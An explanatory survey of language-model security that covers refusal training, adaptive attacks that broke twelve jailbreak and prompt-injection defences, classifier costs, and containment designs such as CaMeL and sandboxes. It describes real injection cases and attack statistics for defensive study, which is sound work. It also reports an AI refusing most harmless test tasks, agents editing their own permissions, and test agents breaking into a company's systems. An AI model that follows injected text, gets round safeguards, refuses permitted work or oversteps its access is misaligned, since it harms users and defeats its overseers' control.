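Cohen's team could guarantee the correct answer for 49 percent of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against changes of size up to 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. A change of size 0.5 spread equally across them moves each by only 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1.73, well outside the guarantee.

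As with the seL4 proof, the guarantee covers only what its designers stated. A person would still recognise a bus with one white pixel or a sticker on its side, but pixel distance does not measure whether an image is still recognisable. The problem is worse in language, where removing the word "not" reverses a sentence by changing three letters, and a complete paraphrase can keep the same meaning. Developers of language models have had to rely mainly on training and testing.

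### Refusals, priorities and filters

A language model that has only learned to continue text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. In refusal training, developers reward the model for declining requests they consider dangerous and for helping with the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test in seven languages in which nobody was trying to defeat this training. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of plainly harmful requests, and to 99.53 percent when the safety instructions from Anthropic's consumer app were added to the conversation. Three slightly older Claude models did better without those instructions, at 96 to 97 percent, so a more capable model does not automatically refuse more reliably.

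To resist prompt injection, developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and both take priority over anything in a web page or email. Some developers also train agents to respect the limits of their sandboxes. These are all learned behaviors. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, object that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. Text that imitates a higher-priority instruction reaches the model in the same form as a real one.

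Developers can also add a learned classifier without retraining the main model. An attacker then has to fool both models at once. However, researchers have been fooling image classifiers since 2013, so the added classifier may be vulnerable too.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers of these defences mostly tested them against published collections of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered this worse than what image researchers had done a decade earlier, and set out to show how misleading it was. They released the study in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

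Researchers attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Their automated attacks used gradients, trial-and-error search, or a language model that learned from its own successes and failures. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Highest success rate of an automated attack |
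|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks off trusted from untrusted text | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | adds a safety instruction tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against injections | 96% |
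| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | screen text with a classifier | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | repeats the run without the user's request and compares the actions | 95% |

For most of the twelve defenses, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 percent. The human attackers broke every defense they tried. On a set of cases that both the humans and the search method attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent. The humans as a group succeeded in all of them, though one person working alone would have done worse.

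Like the stack canary, Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker does not know. Attacks on Data Sentinel redirected the model to a different task without disturbing the secret test, just as some overwrites miss the canary. Secrecy gave MELON little protection, since the attack on it succeeded 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95 percent with full knowledge.

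Many of the injections that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office messages, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of real mail. Stacking several classifiers did not solve this. Nasr and colleagues still thought classifiers were worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

Three of the defences trained the model on examples of attacks, and all three failed almost completely. As with images, training on attacks prepared in advance did not protect against new ones. OpenAI trains its browser agent against injections that its own attacker has just discovered, which is closer to the version of adversarial training that worked. But that version covered changes up to a fixed size, and there is no obvious way to set such a limit on the content of an email.

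The study shows that all twelve defences can be broken, but not how much effort each one takes to break. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors will defeat it. That is the right test for a defence that is supposed to stop attacks, but for a mitigation, the effort an attack takes also matters. The twelve did not include the most expensive classifiers that AI companies run on their own products.

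### What stronger classifiers cost

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers to stop jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the original system. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the reply as the model writes it. The developers train both on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written description of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. They can revise the constitution and generate new conversations when a new threat appears.

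*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protection required 23 percent more computing and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, or 3,800 of every million requests. Most of those refusals were presumably false alarms, since very few users are trying to build a weapon.

The design also assumed that a classifier could judge a reply without seeing the request. Attackers found replies that looked innocent on their own, so Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange" classifier that reads the two together. It took 50 percent more compute to run. To reduce this, they added a classifier that uses less compute to screen every exchange and pass about 10 percent to the exchange classifier. The first classifier does not refuse anything itself, so its false alarms do not reach the user.

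Anthropic paid people to attack each version in search of universal jailbreaks. In this test, a universal jailbreak was a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The table counts a wider group of serious failures, in which one attack got the model to answer six or more of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. It also gives approximate running costs, taking the original design as 1.

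| Version | Attack queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The failure rate appears to halve, but the counts are small. At the original rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious failures, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five. Attackers also seem to have needed more time. They took an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks of the original design, and 100 hours to find the only one against the exchange classifier.

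The final version adds linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the main model's internal activity as input. The model already computes this activity to write its reply, so the probes add almost no computation. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic and needed a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. If the original design added 23 percent to the total computation, this one adds a little under 1 percent. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

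That result may not last. The paid attackers had found no universal jailbreak for the preceding two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme found one with automated tools and considerable effort. Still, software mitigations that slowed programs by more than about 10 percent seldom spread, and the overhead of these classifiers fell from well above that level to well below it in a year.

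An attacker whose jailbreak succeeds may also end up with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two jailbreaks. Its score fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32.3 percent with the other, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The gap suggests that attackers could look for a jailbreak that reduces the model's performance less.

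### Hours of expert work

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compares the effort needed to attack two leading systems released six months apart. On the older system, an expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. On the newer one, an expert needed more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and had to invent a new attack.

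But the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so a jailbreak does not always make the model less capable. Seven hours is less than a full day's work for one expert, although a beginner would probably take much longer.

Protection was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break. Their users can train the refusals away or switch off the classifiers, and the developer can't fix copies that are already on other people's computers.

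More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the models the Institute compared, scientific ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A stronger model can be easier to attack if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. The Institute attributed most of the variation to how much work each company had put into its defences. The time needed for a jailbreak therefore depends on continued work on defences and will not necessarily rise as models improve.

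Results for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 look stronger, at least for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model's safeguards. It did not find a universal jailbreak or get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, its testers used only requests that were individually acceptable, such as asking for a fix and a way to check that it worked. Four of these sessions led to an exploit after a weaker model supplied the most dangerous parts. Blocking the requests would also have blocked programmers repairing their own software. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1's help.

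What counts as a jailbreak is also not always clear. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken the earlier Fable 5. The company said some of the outputs had not come from the model and the rest contained only general information already public.

### One attempt and many

Successful prompt injections are easier to count than successful jailbreaks, because a test can check whether the agent followed the hidden instructions. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selecting ones that worked well across different models. In results reported by Anthropic, Fable 5.1 followed 0.1 percent of the injections on a single try. The chance that at least one attack succeeded was 0.7 percent after ten tries and 1.0 percent after fifteen. After fifteen tries, the chance was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the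 most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others.

A low success rate on one try is reassuring only if the attacker gets few tries. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, the formula used earlier for address guesses gives 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The chance can be much lower if the tries are not independent. Suppose one task in a hundred is always vulnerable and the other 99 are always safe. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but an attacker who picks one task at random and keeps attacking it has a 1 percent chance of success no matter how many times she tries.

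Anthropic's figures show where real models fall between these extremes. The table compares those figures with the results expected if each try were independent. For Fable 5.1, it uses the underlying count of five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07 percent.

| Model | One try | Ten tries, measured | Ten tries, if independent | Fifteen tries, measured | Fifteen tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
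| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For Fable 5.1, the rates rise almost exactly as they would if each try were independent. If that continued, an attacker's chance of success would be about 7 percent after 100 tries and about 50 percent after 1,000. Five successes are too few for a precise estimate, so the true figure for 100 tries could plausibly be from 2 to 15 percent.

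Older results show attack success rising more slowly as attempts accumulate. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 tests found that a single injection succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards. If attempts were independent and each succeeded at that rate, the chance of at least one success would pass 98 percent after 20 attempts. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards, so nearly all attempts must have failed on some tasks. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. Fable 5.1 shows a similar difference on Gray Swan's benchmark, with an attack success rate after fifteen attempts of 4.1 percent when it worked through a screen, 0.3 percent in coding and zero when it used other tools.

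The benchmark replays attacks written for other models, which probably makes Fable 5.1 look safer than it would be against someone who studied it. Anthropic says models targeted in the competitions usually do worse because people tailored attacks to them, and it excludes those models from the comparison. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than one whose attempts are independent.

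The number of victims matters as well as the number of tries. Address randomisation gives each computer a different memory layout, but everyone who uses the same version of a model has the same defence. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, and an injection that works reliably will affect every agent that reads it.

To reduce the remaining risk, Anthropic adds probes that inspect incoming material and, in its coding product, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The company argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. They inspect different things, which should help, but both are trained models, and the combined image defences of 2017 are a reason to measure how often they fail together.

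### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI and David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

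David C still recommends hardening, as long as nobody treats it as a complete fix. Marking outside text as data makes injection harder, but blocking known phrases does little because an attacker can reword them. He warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. He also recommends logging an agent's failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failures may reveal the attack.

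David C's advice puts more weight on limiting what the agent can do. It relies on ordinary code to restrict the agent's actions, as in CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. Under this approach, an agent that reads email from strangers should have no more authority than a stranger would. If an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

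## Containing language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

The simplest defence against prompt injection is to tell the model to ignore instructions in outside text, and much of hardening is an attempt to make the model do so. Developers who rely on containment assume the model will sometimes follow those instructions anyway, and build the rest of the system so that little harm results.

### Two models and a controller

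Willison described an early design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model issues commands to the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and have it summarised. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then issues a command to display VAR2. The privileged model can send or delete emails, but it handles only the variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it.

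The privileged model therefore can't read the summary and decide what to do next. Willison allowed one exception, for answers from a fixed list that the controller can check. One design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe depends on such answers. In an example Willison recounts, an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer and be included, but the answer can't contain a new instruction.

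Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It made the software more complicated, and one mistake that let outside text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treated everything the user typed as trusted, including text an attacker had persuaded the user to paste in.

### CaMeL

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found another gap. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to open the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the details, and an attacker who has tampered with the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

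The researchers built CaMeL to prevent this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the request about Bob, the steps are roughly these:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To get Bob's address, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must reply with something in the form of an email address.
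3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the notes, so its label records that.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and the address is unknown, the interpreter asks the user to approve the message.

The document can now go to the attacker's address only if the user approves it. Some substitutions would still pass the check without adding a step to the plan. The tampered notes could give the address of a colleague on the trusted list, so that the document goes to the wrong person. They could also name a different document that Bob is allowed to read.

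The policy matters as much as the plan, because without a policy the interpreter still prevents extra steps but sends the document to whatever address the quarantined model returns.

### What the guarantee costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, workplace messages and travel. In the attack versions, some of the material the agent reads contains an injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues compared several defences for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the table gives its published figures.

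| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| A model that removes suspicious instructions from what the agent reads | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

When nobody was attacking, CaMeL's task completion rate was nearly 30 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks because the injections disrupted the undefended agent. On these figures, CaMeL completes more tasks overall only if attackers tamper with at least 87 percent of them. The case for using it therefore depends on how much damage a single successful attack would do.

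The learned filter in the last row also stopped every attack, with much less overhead, but this is limited evidence for hardening. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who built the filter, argued that the benchmark's attacks were too weak and designed stronger ones. Many learned defences have stopped nearly all fixed attacks and then failed against adaptive ones. CaMeL's zero attack success rate has a better explanation, which is that no wording of an injection can add a step to a plan that already exists. Success rates on a fixed set of attacks don't measure this difference.

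Other tests of CaMeL gave quite different completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent). In *AutoDojo* (2026), an agent using the newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 52.6 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 77.2 percent without it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67 percent.

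Some of the loss occurs because the program must be written to handle each tool's output before any model has seen an example of it. Developers therefore have to document the format of every output in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, no plan written beforehand can contain the right steps. Tallam and Miller also estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a job involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

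The paper also notes that the labels don't cover every way information can leak. If a program repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, anyone who counts the requests learns the number. The seL4 proof had a similar gap, since it covered only the channels in its model of the hardware.

### Screens and teams of agents

Planning ahead is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans with branches for the screens the agent might encounter. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. With the strongest models, the agent kept up to 57 percent of its normal performance.

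An attacker still couldn't add a step, but could influence which branch the agent took. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the plan's routine for dismissing such notices clicked it. A policy on clicks would not have helped much, because the same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this to be probabilistic, as hardening is.

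Agents that delegate work to each other create another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without any policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinator treated it as data but included it in its message to the notification agent. Because the notification agent treated everything from the coordinator as a request from its user, it planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

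All three agents had kept to their own plans. The failure resembles one that can occur when C code passes a corrupted pointer to Rust code. Each side has its own protection, but neither checks what passes between them. The remedy resembles a parameterised query. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent separate inputs for instructions and values, and made the interpreter reject any instruction that contained a tool's output.

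They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, using five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the separate inputs. The rate without CaMeL varied widely by model, from 36.1 percent for GPT-4.1 to 1.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Containment therefore had little left to improve for the strongest models on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

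Resistance to injection may also make a model less useful. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it classified the test environment as suspicious. CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional work, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across the five models but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

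### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is instead a checklist they can apply to any design. It allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and act externally.

A developer could let an email assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless the user approves the draft. Removing its access to private data would also comply, but the assistant could then do little with email. A programming agent with access to a company's internal systems could be restricted to reading material by known authors. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, an agent might research a topic on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it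 opens internal files.

The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of an injection. An agent that reads hostile web pages and private files but can't send anything may still give its user a false answer. Meta acknowledges this, and also that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody to approve their actions.

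### Sandboxes for coding agents

The best published figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on the user's own computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users had approved about 93 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But Anthropic also found that the more requests people received, the less attention they paid to each one.

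Its first remedy was a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the operating system limits which folders the agent can change and which servers it can contact, and the agent asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Both limits are necessary. If the agent could contact any server, it could send out the user's secret keys, and if it could change any file, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut approval requests by 84 percent.

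Anthropic later added a classifier that can approve commands on the user's behalf. It blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of actions in which the agent oversteps. The company recommends using it inside a sandbox, since it can't replace one.

In an internal Anthropic test, a researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude to send the employee's access credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text does not prevent this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the transfer. Willison had warned in 2023 that users might paste in hostile text.

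The sandboxes had weaknesses too. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can access only the folders the user has shared, but it must also be able to reach Anthropic's servers for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a shared file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, which was approved. Anthropic now also checks whose account the request uses. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized".

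In another case, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so an attacker's settings file could run commands before the user answered. According to Anthropic's own report, the established sandboxing software held up in all its products, and the faults were in the parts the company had written itself. Few competitors have published anything comparable. Willison (2026) praised the report and noted that companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to judge them.

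### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing policy outside it, and supports this argument with eleven attacks on real products.

| Product | What its design took for granted | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Links in its replies carry no private data | The user's emails, after one click |
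| ChatGPT's memory | Only the user influences what it stores | All later conversations |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent moves data between sites only for the user | Personal details |
| DeepSeek | The browser can safely display the model's output | Control of the user's account |
| Command-line tools | The model's output is plain text | Control of the clipboard, leaked data |
| Claude Code | A basic network command needs no approval | Secret keys |
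| Cursor | A support ticket contains only information | Passwords and cloud credentials |
| Amp | The agent won't change its own permissions | Any command on the programmer's computer |
| Devin, first case | The agent shares its workspace only for testing | All the agent's files |
| Devin, second case | The agent contacts only servers it needs | Passwords and keys |
| An agent that operates a computer | Web pages can't lead it to run commands | Any command on the computer |

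*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) analysed eleven attacks on language-model agents. Its summary attributes all eleven to a failure to control where information flows, and six to excess privilege as well. Researchers in other areas of security had known about both problems for decades. The attacks are not a random sample, however, since ten come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper.

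The analysis is also retrospective, since nobody rebuilt the products with the proposed defences and retried the attacks. Some of the remedies are simple, such as preventing an agent from editing its own permissions, but others need methods that don't exist yet. For the attack on ChatGPT Operator, the paper rejects making the user confirm every page visit, which it considers too burdensome, and describes a better mechanism as an open problem.

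The paper accepts that training can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls cost money and make agents slower and less useful. But it rejects the objection that robust models are enough, arguing that a model should not be the only thing deciding what is permitted. Requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous, and a model may interpret the same request differently when an attacker changes the surrounding text, whereas a monitor applies the same rule each time. Anthropic's figures for a Gray Swan benchmark show how persistence helps attackers. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

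The paper also argues that when a developer tightens a policy by removing a permission, everything the old policy prohibited stays prohibited, as long as the monitor works correctly. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, and newer models have sometimes refused harmful requests less reliably than older ones. This is a strong reason to put fixed limits outside the model, provided that someone can specify the right ones.

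### Four open-source agents

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined how far existing agents apply these ideas. They compared the model to an untrusted computer user and the software that runs the model to the operating system's kernel. They tried sixteen attacks on four open-source assistants that can use a person's files and accounts and install third-party add-ons.

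| Agent | Approach | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security first | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | As little code as possible | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as the agent's own code and stored passwords. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. One worked on NemoClaw, one on IronClaw and none on Nanobot. The researchers had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default.

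The sandboxes did not separate people who shared an agent. On all four, one user could obtain another's conversations, and an attacker could make the agent message strangers. All four also put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. They enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming messages, two jobs that OpenSSH's developers had separated in 2002.

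Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries, and some attacks required the user to have installed a malicious add-on. IronClaw's count was low partly because it lacks some features. Most of the tests used a single open-weight model. When the researchers repeated those tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5, most of the attacks still worked, some after changes to the wording, so using a more capable model did not make up for the missing protections.

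### What a policy leaves open

Pirch and colleagues think established techniques could fix many of these weaknesses. Deciding what the agent should be allowed to do is harder. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in a programming project. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then it has read text an attacker may have written. Clearing its memory before setting the new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose track of the work so far.

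A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can request permissions in advance, but an agent's policy has to follow from whatever its user types. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that nobody can yet translate such requests into formal rules that are guaranteed to match what the user meant. For instance, a rule against sharing sensitive data needs a definition of "sensitive" that software can check. Developers can have a model write the policy, but the monitor will then enforce any mistakes in it.

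Open-ended tasks make this worse, because the user often wants the agent to discover what to do along the way, for example from a tool's manual. The usual solution is to ask a person about doubtful cases. That brings back the problem of tired approvers, so a policy that often requires approval may protect less than it appears to.

Restricting an agent's actions also does little to prevent harm from the text it produces. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden instruction to forward it to an outside address. CaMeL would stop the agent from sending the file, but the instruction could appear in the agent's summary, and the user might follow it herself. Jailbreaks are even harder to contain this way, since the harm is often in the answer itself. Developers then have to rely on refusal training, classifiers that screen the text, or limits on who can use the model.

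## AI systems that find and exploit bugs, 2026

The interpreters and sandboxes that confine AI agents can have bugs, like any other software. Until recently, turning such a bug into a working exploit usually took an expert days or weeks. In 2026 language models began doing much of this work for tens to thousands of dollars.

AI systems that find and exploit bugs with little expert labor affect all three software strategies. Defenders can find and fix more bugs, but attackers can find them too. Mitigations that worked mainly by using up experts' time become less useful. A sandbox still limits what an attacker can reach, but attackers can now search for a way out with less effort.

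### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers instead of releasing it publicly, so that they could fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model, when asked, found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

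The researchers ran many copies of the model on a program's source code, assigned each a different file, and had another copy check the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network, even though OpenBSD's developers had prioritized security throughout those years.

How far the model got in exploiting a bug depended on the defences around it. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that let a stranger take complete control of a file server. A stack canary would normally have obstructed this attack, but with the setting used, the compiler didn't add one to the affected function. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise its kernel's address.

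Linux was harder to attack. The model found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them in several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layered defences. The model did better when the attacker already had an account on the machine, combining two to four flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases.

The model also found a memory-corruption bug in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The program is written in a memory-safe language, but the bug was in one of the unsafe operations it needs to control hardware. A malicious customer could have used the bug to write to memory outside their virtual machine, though the model did not produce a working exploit.

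### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish mitigations that work mainly through friction, by making an exploit tedious to write, from those that impose hard barriers, such as address randomisation and non-executable memory. They expect the first kind to become "considerably weaker" because a model gets through tedious steps quickly.

Yet several of the Linux exploits they describe got past address randomisation. In one case, the kernel exposed an address by design. It is therefore more useful to define a hard barrier as one that no amount of work on the first bug will overcome, rather than one that nobody passes. Address randomisation with enough random bits fits this definition, since even a clever attacker needs a second bug that leaks an address.

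Randomisation protects a program only to the extent that a second bug is hard to find, and AI models are making second bugs easier to find. It should remain most effective in programs whose developers have already removed most of the bugs.

### Two benchmarks for exploits

ExploitBench, developed by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. V8 has its own sandbox, which separates a web page's objects from the rest of the process's memory. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model achieved it on any flaw under the same conditions, although one did on two of the flaws with its own proprietary tools.

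All the models could trigger the flaws, and several made progress inside V8's sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. An attacker who fully succeeded on this benchmark would control roughly one browser tab, and would still have to escape Chrome's outer sandbox to reach the user's files.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. OpenAI's agents were running this test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. With a two-hour limit and mitigations switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks (17 percent), compared with 15 (under 2 percent) for Claude Opus 4.6. Including attempts that succeeded through some other flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36.

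Cheng and colleagues report ExploitGym results only with mitigations off, so the results don't show how many of the 157 exploits the mitigations would have stopped. ExploitBench, which includes V8's sandbox, is better evidence about defended software.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI was concerned that the model had learned about the older flaws it was tested on during training, so it built a second version of the benchmark from 20 V8 flaws disclosed more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0 percent on those and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. The model may have already known the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. During this test the model also found and used two V8 flaws that nobody had reported.

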